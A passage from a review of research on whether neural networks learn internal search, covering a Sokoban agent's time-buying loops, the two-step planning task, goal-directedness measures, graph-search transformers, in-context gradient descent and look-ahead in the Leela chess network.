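Garriga-Alonso and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a loop and returned to its starting square without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. They suspected that looping was a way to get more computation before committing to a push, since the agent could not stand still.

Several observations support this. Most loops started within the first five steps of a level, when much of the plan is still missing and a bad push can make the level unsolvable. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early loops. In one level, the agent originally wandered up and down before its first push. When made to wait, it went straight to the first box and then played the same solution.

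In the most informative experiment, the experimenters made the agent wait for *n* steps whenever it was about to walk a loop of *n* steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then made exactly the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps, which is as long as the median solution to a training level. In 82% of cases, no new loop began during the *n* steps after the wait. If particular positions simply triggered walking in circles, the agent should still have walked in circles after waiting there.

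A later version of the paper describes new agents that were trained with the option to stand still, at a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1 points per step. The penalty for moving was always 0.1. As the penalty for standing still fell, the agents stood still more and walked in fewer loops, while the total time they spent on the two stayed roughly constant. Probes of the original network also showed that its internal plan improved faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them.

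The loops make a fixed warm-up period an unlikely explanation for the thinking-time effect. The researchers recorded 13,702 loops across the 50,000 medium levels, so the agent evidently didn't need one on every level. Training seems to have shaped when the agent takes extra time. The benefit of forced waiting appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps, then slowly shrank on medium levels while it kept growing on hard ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the network's heuristics improved and that the network got better at pacing when a level required it.

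*Pacing Outside the Box*, an Alignment Forum summary of this work, calls the network a mesa-optimizer. The behaviour alone doesn't establish this, because an agent could take extra time on difficult levels without searching or representing an objective.

### The two-step task

Psychologists face a similar problem with people and animals. They distinguish model-based choice, which uses a model of the world to predict the result of each action, from model-free choice, which repeats actions that were rewarded in the past. Model-based choice is closer to search because it evaluates options by their predicted consequences.

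The traditional test is devaluation. A rat learns to press one lever for one flavour of food and another lever for a different flavour. The experimenter then makes one food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and lets the rat press the levers again without delivering any food. A model-based rat should avoid the lever that produced that food, while a model-free rat should show no preference, because pressing that lever has never itself led to a bad outcome.

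In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that poses this kind of challenge on every trial. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen then offers two more options, whose chances of paying money drift slowly over the session.

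The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose, to simplify, that each screen has only one option and the person values both screens at 0.5. They choose A, land on the blue screen against the odds, and win. If they move their estimate halfway towards the outcome, the blue screen is now worth 0.75. A model-based chooser works out the value of each first choice from the chances of reaching each screen:

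Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

They should switch to B, even though choosing A was just rewarded. A model-free chooser credits A with the reward, raises A's value from 0.5 to 0.75, and chooses A again.

| What followed the first choice | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
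| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on about 200 trials each and found both patterns. Reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as the model-free account predicts. But the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which would make no difference to a simple model-free learner. When they fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

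### Passing the test without planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated artificial agents on this task, so they knew which strategy each agent used. Planning gave almost no advantage in the original version of the task. The model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, against 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning does not improve accuracy.

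That matters for animals, which tend to rely on a simple habit when a complicated strategy brings no extra reward. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a version in which planning increases reward more. The common transition happens 80% of the time, and each second-stage state has one option. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the model-based agent was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

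In this version, the model-free agent also produced the pattern that is supposed to reveal planning, even though its learning rule ignored whether a transition was common or rare. The pattern arose because each combination of events tends to occur on particular trials. A choice is correct here if it usually leads to the state that currently gives more reward.

| Events on the trial | After a correct choice | After a wrong choice |
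|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 64% | 16% |
| Common transition, no reward | 16% | 64% |
| Rare transition, reward | 4% | 16% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 16% | 4% |

An agent tends to choose correctly when it already values one option well above the other, and it will then probably repeat that choice whatever happens. A reward after a common transition is four times as likely to follow a correct choice as a wrong one, while a reward after a rare transition is four times as likely to follow a wrong one. A model-free agent therefore repeats its choice more often when a reward follows a common transition than when it follows a rare one, and so misleadingly resembles a planner. Akam and colleagues confirmed that an existing correction, which allows for the tendency to repeat correct choices, removes this pattern for the model-free agent but not for the planner.

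Two other agents pass even the corrected test. One follows a table with four entries, which it can learn by ordinary model-free methods:

| Last trial ended in | With a reward | Without a reward |
|---|---|---|
| The state A usually leads to | choose A | choose B |
| The state B usually leads to | choose B | choose A |

This "reward-as-cue" agent doesn't predict anything when it chooses. A tester can distinguish it from a planner only over longer runs of trials, because nothing before the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's estimates build up over many trials.

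The other agent is harder to distinguish from a planner. It assumes that one of the two states is currently better, estimates which one from the whole history of rewards, and has a fixed response for each case. It was rewarded about as often as the planner, and its choices looked very similar in all the standard analyses. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting a model of each strategy to the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials. With only a few hundred trials from a real subject, who might also mix strategies, the comparison could easily fail.

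They don't think this undermines most of the human results. The first problem is very weak in the original version of the task, and people in those studies were told in advance how the transitions worked and had little time to learn such shortcuts. Well-trained animals are a greater concern, and by the same reasoning so are neural networks, which may train for billions of steps.

Devaluation isn't a perfect test either. Some learners store a successor representation, a prediction of which states tend to follow each action, and combine it with the current value of those states. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes how such a learner responds to devaluation. It can stop pressing the lever for bad food without simulating what will happen, because it has already stored what pressing the lever leads to.

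Akam and colleagues propose changing the transitions as well as the rewards, so that action A sometimes leads where B used to. The four-entry table would then give wrong answers, while a planner could update its model and keep planning. The more sophisticated agent would need fixed responses for combinations of which state is rewarded and which action leads there. This makes a shortcut harder to learn, as moving the walls does in the maze, but an agent could still learn one with enough practice.

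### Pursuing a goal without searching

Some behavioural measures ask whether a system acts as if it had a goal, which is a different question from whether it searches. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain a system either mechanically or by its beliefs and desires. They call a system a device when we describe it directly as a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when we describe it by what it optimises. They then compare how well the two kinds of description predict its behaviour:

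P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over possible devices. The formula assumes that the two kinds of description were equally likely before the behaviour was observed.

Suppose the piece in the four-column maze moves right, right, down, down from B1. We assume that an agent's goal is equally likely to be any of the other nine open squares, and that the agent takes a shortest route and stops on arrival. If its goal is D3, it always makes these moves. If its goal is C3, which is five moves away in either direction, it makes them half the time. No other goal would produce these moves, so M_g = (1 + ½)/9 = 1/6. For devices, we assume that every table assigning one of four moves to each square is equally likely. The four moves start from four different squares, so M_d = 1/4⁴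 = 1/256. The probability that the piece is an agent is then about 98%.

A piece that follows the original lookup table gets the same 98%, although it does no search. Orseau and colleagues wouldn't count this as an error, because they ask which description predicts better. They make the same point with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays at a high level even without its usual tree search, and "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

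The answer also depends on which devices and goals the observer considers, and on how likely each seems beforehand. Orseau and colleagues' experiments used four goals and about 10¹⁴ possible devices in a small grid world. If the observer instead considers every possible program and favours short ones, some devices will contain a general interpreter for agents. The agent description's advantage over the device description is then limited by the length of that interpreter.

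MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly behaviour points to a particular goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, asks how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random:

MEG_U(π) = max_p E_π[ Σ (log p(d | s) − log(1/n)) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, *d* is a decision, *s* is what the system can observe when it makes the decision, and *n* is the number of options. The sum is over all the system's decisions. The comparison policy *p* can have any level of competence at pursuing U, but must otherwise be as random as possible. A system can therefore be goal-directed without being very good at reaching its goal.

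MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best comparison policy also chooses the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability for the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

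The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. But a mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

When the goal is unknown, the result is the highest score over a class of possible utility functions. This result depends heavily on the class chosen. If the class included a function that rewarded exactly the moves a system makes, any deterministic system would get the maximum score, as the bottle cap did.

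MEG doesn't reliably detect search. If U rewards reaching D3 in four moves, the lookup table and A* both get the highest possible score, 4 × log₂ 4 = 8 bits, although only A* searches. If the goal is instead B3 and A* has the faulty map that sends it into the wall at B2, it still searches, but its MEG for reaching B3 in four moves is almost zero. A high score suggests that it may be worth looking for a goal inside the system, but it doesn't show whether the system reaches that goal by search.

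### Block's table

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument against judging a mind by its behaviour in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of fixed length, such as an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints its next line. The machine would reply sensibly throughout the test, but all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who wrote the stored conversations.

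Block accepted that no one could build such a machine, but he needed it to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing about what intelligence is. His argument also gives one answer to the question Guez and colleagues asked about a perfect imitation of a planner. If planning means going through a certain process, the imitation may not be planning, however good its moves are.

For someone testing a real network, the size of the table matters more. On a Sokoban board with 8 × 8 playable squares and no walls inside it, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to place four boxes, four targets and a player on separate squares. Storing just a first move for each, at two bits per move, would take about 4.3 terabytes. The DRC that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained also handles boards full of walls, yet it takes up only about 5 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter. That is about 840,000 times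 less, so it can't contain Block's table.

The DRC could still contain a good set of heuristics rather than a search procedure. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which chooses each move in a single pass and carries nothing over to the next. It solved 97.9% of ordinary levels, against 99.3% for the DRC. On hard levels the difference was larger, 26.2% against 42.8%. But when they compared versions of the two networks that did equally well on ordinary levels, the DRC had no particular advantage on the hard ones. Either network might be searching, and we can't tell which from their scores.

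Even if we knew that a network was searching, its moves might not identify the algorithm. A* and breadth-first search both find shortest routes in the maze, so they return identical moves when there is only one shortest route. Taufeeque and colleagues had to examine the DRC's weights to find out how it arrives at its plans. The weights extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

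## Small transformers trained on search problems

Path-finding in graphs is a good test of claims about learned search because the correct algorithms are well known. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. A maze, for example, is a graph whose nodes are the open squares. Researchers can generate as many graphs as they need, train a small transformer on them from scratch, and compare its internal computation with those algorithms.

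### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a network to find the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to a given leaf. Each node in a binary tree has at most two children, and a leaf has none. The input listed the tree's edges in random order, followed by the goal leaf and the root. The network had 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head, the part of a transformer that copies information between positions in the input. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

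Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, put the number of possible trees at about 2 × 10¹⁹, so the network can't have memorised them. In one of their examples, the root is 4, the goal is 9, and the correct path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. Node 4 also has a second child, 13, and nothing about the two children shows which one leads to 9. Going up from 9 is easy, however, because every node except the root has exactly one parent. The network of Brinkmann and colleagues works backwards in this way:

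| Layer | What the attention head does | Node reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | joins the two ends of each edge, and copies the goal to the final position | 9 |
| 2 | finds the edge that ends at 9 and copies its other end | 5 |
| 3 | does the same for 5 | 2 |
| 4 | does the same for 2 | 8 |
| 5 | does the same for 8 | 4 |

The node before the root is 8, so the network outputs 8. A network with L layers can climb L − 1 edges this way, which is five here.

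Linear probes support the first row. A probe at the position of an edge's end node identified the whole edge with an F1 score of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 (perfect) after it. The score of a probe for the goal at the final position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

For the climbing itself, Brinkmann and colleagues used a stricter test called causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two edges above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. They swapped such outputs and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

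(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random).

The three L terms are the average prediction errors with the swap, for random guessing, and for the intact network. A score of 1 means the swap did not increase the error. The score was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges, but for longer paths the explanation held only for the first four layers.

The network has two other methods for longer paths. In one, it starts extra climbs from other nodes and stores them at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. If the final position holds the stretch from B to the goal and a comma holds the stretch from A to B, the network can join them. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these spare positions with those from another tree, performance was unaffected on paths of up to four edges and barely changed on paths of five, but it fell on longer paths.

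The last two layers also apply a heuristic that favours children that aren't leaves, which is sensible when the goal is far away because the path can't continue through a leaf. Here the experimenters could show that one network combines an algorithm with a heuristic, and roughly where one takes over from the other.

Maltoni and Ferrara also trained a six-layer transformer on this task and describe the same backward climb. Unless training included the whole path, their networks learned only when biases in the data offered a shortcut. They suggest that the whole path acts as a curriculum, presumably because its later steps start close to the goal and are easier to learn.

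It is doubtful whether this climb is a search. It resembles one in that the network represents nodes it will output later, uses them to choose the next node, and accepts any leaf as its goal. But each node in a tree has at most one parent, so a climb from a leaf has no alternatives to compare. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, similarly criticize theoretical work on trees because trees largely remove the need for genuine search. A graph in which several edges can lead into the same node is a better test.

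### How far each layer can reach

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that a transformer can learn a version of the faster, doubling method described earlier, which they call path-merging. Each node has a list of nodes it can reach, and in every layer it adds the lists of nodes at the far end of its own. In the maze, suppose the piece is on B1 and the goal is D3. The possible first moves are to C1 and A1, whose lists grow as follows:

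| After layer | Moves covered | List at C1 | List at A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B1, C1, D1 | A1, A2, B1 |
| 2 | 2 | adds A1, D2 | adds A3, C1 |
| 3 | 4 | adds A2, A3, C3, **D3** | adds B3, C3, D1, D2 |

After layer 2, C1's list includes D2, and D2's list includes D3, so layer 3 adds D3 to C1's list. A1's list still lacks D3, the goal, because A1 is five moves away from it. The network can therefore choose C1.

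The first layer only reads the edges, and each later layer can double the distance the lists cover. With L layers, the lists cover up to 2^(L−1) moves, or 32 with six layers. Making the layers wider would not raise this limit.

A fourth layer would put D3 on both lists, because the maze is a ring and either first move can lead there. To find the shortest route, a network would also have to record which list included the goal first. Saparov and colleagues avoided this problem by using graphs with one-way edges and no loops, and accepting any first step that could lead to the goal.

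### Learning to search larger graphs

Their main network had six layers, and they trained it on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes. Each input listed a graph's edges, a start and a goal, and the network had to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", which is roughly how many steps the network must examine to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

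The network's performance depended heavily on the graphs it was trained on. Simple random graphs nearly always had a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of five. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced set with equal numbers of graphs at each lookahead up to 20. They also removed clues, such as the start being the only node with no incoming edge. A network trained on this set was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing higher.

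To find the algorithm, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered the input to find out what information each important attention step depended on. They counted an example as explained if a chain of path-merging steps carried information to the output about every node on the correct path. By this criterion, the algorithm explained almost all examples in the trained networks, but the method didn't find the algorithm in an untrained network.

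This is good evidence that path-merging produces the answer, but weaker evidence that the network compares alternatives. Saparov and colleagues concluded that the network searches from every node in parallel, but their criterion only requires merges along the correct path. A network could meet it without building a list for the wrong branch.

The reconstruction may explain why the network failed on graphs only slightly harder than those in training. The network often merged shorter lists than it could have, presumably because it had more layers than its training graphs required and so could solve them without learning the full doubling.

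Training became much less reliable as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on 236 million examples, trying 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. Almost none of the runs on the largest graphs learned the task. Larger models didn't help much. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they reached a partial solution sooner, but a model's size had no clear relation to how much training it needed to find the full solution. Saparov and colleagues saw the same trouble in models closer to current language models, and in models that wrote out their search.

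They left open whether much larger models would do better. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this on star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave the start and the goal is at the end of one. Bachmann and Nagarajan had earlier found that transformers fail completely on this task, which seemed to contradict Saparov and colleagues. Xu and colleagues argue that a mixture of short and long problems lets a network learn a strategy on the short ones and extend it to the long ones. To remove this help, they trained each model on a single path length.

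| Model | Longest path it learned, in steps |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in its prompt but no fine-tuning | 7 |

These figures are generous, since a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with any number of branches. The number of layers can't be the only cause of the limits, because training in these experiments failed well before reaching what the depth of the network allows. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't raise its limit, and language models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, although they learned nothing when trained directly on eight steps.

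The small transformer also seemed to work backwards. On problems with three or more branches that it had learned to solve, its attention concentrated on the correct path and moved from the goal towards the start. On problems it failed, its attention spread almost evenly over the branches. This agrees with the mechanism Brinkmann and colleagues found, though Xu and colleagues observed attention and didn't intervene on it.

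Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, also disputes that transformers are incapable of the star task. He argues that a model trained on every node of the path learns a shortcut, which leaves too little training signal for the one hard choice, the first step. Several changes to training made the task solvable.

### Algorithms and their imitations

Theoretical results differ on how far a transformer can look with a given number of layers. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers are enough for a transformer to write out a depth-first search, going down one branch until it gets stuck and then backtracking. They also prove that further layers let it check whether the goal is nearby before it chooses a branch. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that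 decides whether two nodes are connected.

The network can triple its range with each layer instead of doubling it. If each node's list covers r steps, attention can match two nodes up to 2r steps apart, because their lists can still overlap. Copying the second node's list to the first then extends the first node's range to 3r steps.

| Method | Steps covered by L layers | With six layers |
|---|---|---|
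| One edge per layer, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' network | L − 1 | 5 |
| Ma and Sojoudi's construction | 1 + 2^(L−3) | 9 |
| Path-merging at full efficiency | 2^(L−1) | 32 |
| Ye and colleagues' construction | 3^L | 729 |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and input formats differ. In particular, the last construction receives the whole table of connections at once, so it doesn't need a layer to read the edges. But the figures show that knowing a network's depth isn't enough to work out how far it can search.

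Ye and colleagues also found that a model can score well on tests while using the wrong method. They trained a standard two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes, and it got almost every connection right on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes each, it almost never got the whole graph right. The longest path in these chains was nine steps, the most two layers can cover in theory.

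The training data caused this, because many of the random graphs contained paths too long for two layers, so the exact algorithm would sometimes have failed on them. Training instead strengthened a heuristic that predicts a connection when both nodes have many edges. The heuristic usually works in random graphs, but it ignores the path between the nodes. When Ye and colleagues removed graphs that were too large for the network's depth, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm.

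A network can also find paths without spreading reachability layer by layer. *Spectral Journey* (2025) found that transformers trained to predict shortest paths assign something like coordinates to the edges, and that distances between these coordinates give approximate shortest paths. This resembles the column-then-row rule in the maze more than path-merging, and a probe for lists of reachable nodes would probably miss it. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that transformers learn connections almost perfectly in grids but struggle with disconnected chains. It offers a similar explanation, that the chains are harder than grids to fit into a few dimensions. The networks in that study learned one graph's edges during training, so the task partly tested memory.

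Graph neural networks, whose nodes pass information along the edges of the input graph, show the same mixture of algorithms and shortcuts. *MINAR* (2026) found that one network, trained to find shortest distances, contained a small circuit that implements Bellman-Ford, a standard algorithm that repeatedly updates each node's distance from the distances of its neighbours. Another network, trained on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together, used a shortcut.

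### One step of gradient descent

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence and reported that the networks had learned to optimise a small model of each sequence as they read it.

Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, and suppose we predict each element by multiplying the previous one by Φ. The squared-error loss is

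½ [(2 − Φ × 1)² + (4 − Φ × 2)²].

If Φ starts at 0, the loss is 10. Gradient descent changes Φ in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which here means adding the step size times 10 (2 × 1 + 4 × 2). With a step size of 0.1, Φ becomes 1, the loss falls to 2.5, and the prediction for the next element is 4. The ideal value is Φ = 2, which predicts 8.

A single layer of linear attention can make the same prediction. It multiplies the current element, 4, by each earlier element, and uses the results to weight the elements that followed them:

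0.1 × [2 × (1 × 4) + 4 × (2 × 4)] = 4.

The new value of Φ is therefore implicit in the calculation, and the layer doesn't need to store it anywhere.

The evidence is very strong for one-layer linear networks. Training gave them almost exactly the weights in this construction, and their error matched that of one well-tuned gradient step. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) later proved that training leads to this solution under a condition on how the sequences begin.

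The evidence about deeper networks is less direct. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the correct next element became easier to read from the activations with each layer. The errors of standard transformers with three and seven layers closely matched those of three and seven steps of a proposed algorithm. They had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to copy the transformers, which makes the match more convincing, but different algorithms can produce similar errors.

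This calculation can reasonably be called optimization, because it reduces a loss on sequences the network has never seen. But it is not general-purpose search, because the loss is fixed. If we wanted to minimize the absolute error instead of the squared error, the first step would depend only on whether each prediction was too high or too low, so Φ would change by 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, and the prediction would be 1.2. No input can make the one-layer network switch to this calculation. Like the program that doubles its input and so gives the derivative of x², the network carries out one special case of a general procedure.

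A single step also does not compare candidates, since the layer never calculates the loss at Φ = 0 or Φ = 1. It is therefore doubtful that the layer meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires a search and an explicitly represented objective. A network that could switch between several losses would be harder to classify, and there is no obvious number of losses at which it would become general-purpose.

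### Testing the detectors

These experiments show that researchers can sometimes identify an algorithm in a small network, but not how often the same methods would miss a search or report one that isn't there. Measuring those error rates would require tests on networks whose algorithms are already known.

*Tracr* (2023) compiles human-readable programs into transformers, so an experimenter knows exactly which algorithm each one runs. *InterpBench* (2024) criticises these compiled networks as unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero. Its own transformers also contain known circuits, but their weights and activations are more like those of ordinary trained networks. Both can test whether a method finds the right circuit, but this is not quite the same as testing whether the method can distinguish search from heuristics.

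The untrained network in Saparov and colleagues' study is a valid but easy negative control, because random weights contain hardly any structure that a method could mistake for search. A trained network that solves its task by a heuristic would be much harder to classify correctly.

Ye and colleagues came closer to such a test. They showed that a trained network's weights split into a part that combines nodes along edges and a part that only counts edges. The relative strength of the two parts indicates which method the network uses, and graphs made of separate chains provide an independent check. However, this relies on a simplified transformer and on knowing in advance what both methods look like. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated their analysis on four more Sokoban networks and found the same plan-extending weights. Such replication is useful, but it doesn't measure how often an analysis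 is wrong.

No published error rates seem to exist for detecting learned search, whether in networks with a search deliberately built in or in trained networks known to lack one. These rates matter a good deal if search is rare. Suppose one network in 20 contains a search, and a detector flags 95% of those networks and 5% of the others. Out of 400 networks, it would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 19, so half of its detections would be false.

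## Look-ahead in a chess network

The transformers in the last section learned tasks that researchers had designed for studying them. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine built to win games. Normally, its neural network suggests moves and judges positions, and a hand-written program called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The engine as a whole looks ahead because programmers wrote it to do so.

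In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search to test whether the network also looks ahead by itself. The network outputs a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. A slightly smaller version that plays this way is rated over 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Any look-ahead has to happen within a single pass, which has 15 layers in the version they studied.

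This network's training gives some reason to expect look-ahead. Leela's developers trained it on the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so it had to match the conclusions of a search without running one. Good heuristics might be enough for that, though.

Leela is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares, and its final score for a move depends only on the activations at the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also represent future moves at their starting and landing squares, so they looked for them there.

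### Choosing the positions

Even strong players choose many moves without calculating, so the researchers wanted positions where heuristics would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a recorded best continuation. They counted each side's turn as a separate move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

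To remove the easy puzzles, they used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters (Leela has 109 million). They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave at most 10% probability to each of the player's moves and Leela gave each of them at least 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because nobody could predict the third move if it depended on an uncertain reply. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set.

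In one of them, White gives check by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the pawn on h7, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and checkmates the king on h8.

Activation patching needs a second position that is almost the same but has a different best move. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece. They kept those where Leela's probability for the original move fell below 10% while the weak network's preference for it barely changed, and chose the one that changed the weak network's predictions least. In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, a square the rook's check has to pass through, so a piece there would prevent the mate two moves later.

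### From h4 to g6

The researchers then patched activations from the altered position into the original one, a single square and layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. (The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).)

In the knight puzzle, h6 matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers. The importance of h6 and g6 is unsurprising, since h6 is the only square where the two inputs differ and the network computes the score of the knight move partly from the activations at g6. But h4 is empty in both positions, and the score does not depend directly on the activations there. It matters only because the rook will land there two moves later.

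The same pattern appeared across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 remaining squares, taken separately for each puzzle, averaged only 0.55.

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), often moves the information on h4 to g6. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, and a single weight controls how much g6 receives from h4. Setting the corresponding weight to zero in each puzzle reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and by less in the rest. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%, which is a large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. Zeroing that weight also had a much larger effect than zeroing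 the head's other 4,095 weights together.

Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from taking information from the square where the third move landed. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so that the network could still represent the move. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is the most direct evidence that the network uses the consequences of a future move as well as its location.

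The researchers also trained a probe to predict the third move. It takes the landing square of the first move, here g6, and gives every square *y* the score

(U *h*ᵧ)ᵀ(V *h*_g6) + c,

where *h* stands for the 768 activations at a square. The learned matrices U and V each reduce these to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The probe predicts the square with the highest score, and a second probe of the same form predicts where the piece comes from. On puzzles that the researchers had kept out of the probe's training, it found the correct landing square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

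The random-network baseline makes it very unlikely that the probe works out the answer from the board by itself. But a random network lacks both heuristics and look-ahead, so the baseline doesn't show how the trained network gets the information.

### Which claims this supports

These experiments support the first two of the four claims in the first section for the selected puzzles, namely that the network represents a future move and that it uses that representation to choose its current move.

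The choice of puzzles strongly affects the results. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. When the reply landed on a different square, the effects were much weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 no longer mattered more than the other 4,095. In a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper (2024), Jenner adds that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, though he had only informal evidence for this.

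The experiments didn't test the third claim, that the network compares alternatives. Jenner explains in his post how a network could look ahead without comparing alternatives. It might follow one promising line and, if that turned out badly, fall back on a move that is usually safe. He strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but his evidence was again informal. He thinks the fourth claim, that Leela contains a retargetable search, is quite unlikely, because any search it has would probably rely on chess-specific heuristics and might have no representation of the objective of winning.

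### The fifth and seventh moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used the same network and methods to study later moves. The fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most groups of puzzles, but the size of the effect depended heavily on what happened just before the fifth move. The last three landing squares are labeled A, B and C, with a letter repeated when two moves land on the same square.

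| Landing squares | What happens | Effect of patching C |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | strong |
| A, B, C | all three moves land on different squares | moderate |
| A, C, C | the player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | weak |

The same order held for the third and fifth moves, and partly for the seventh. Head L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's square directly to the first move's square, mainly in puzzles of the first type. A mechanism that works at several distances is harder to explain as a set of memorised rules, one for each distance. But the mechanism seems to specialise in sacrifices, and Cruz found at least one group of puzzles that didn't fit. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more when it didn't.

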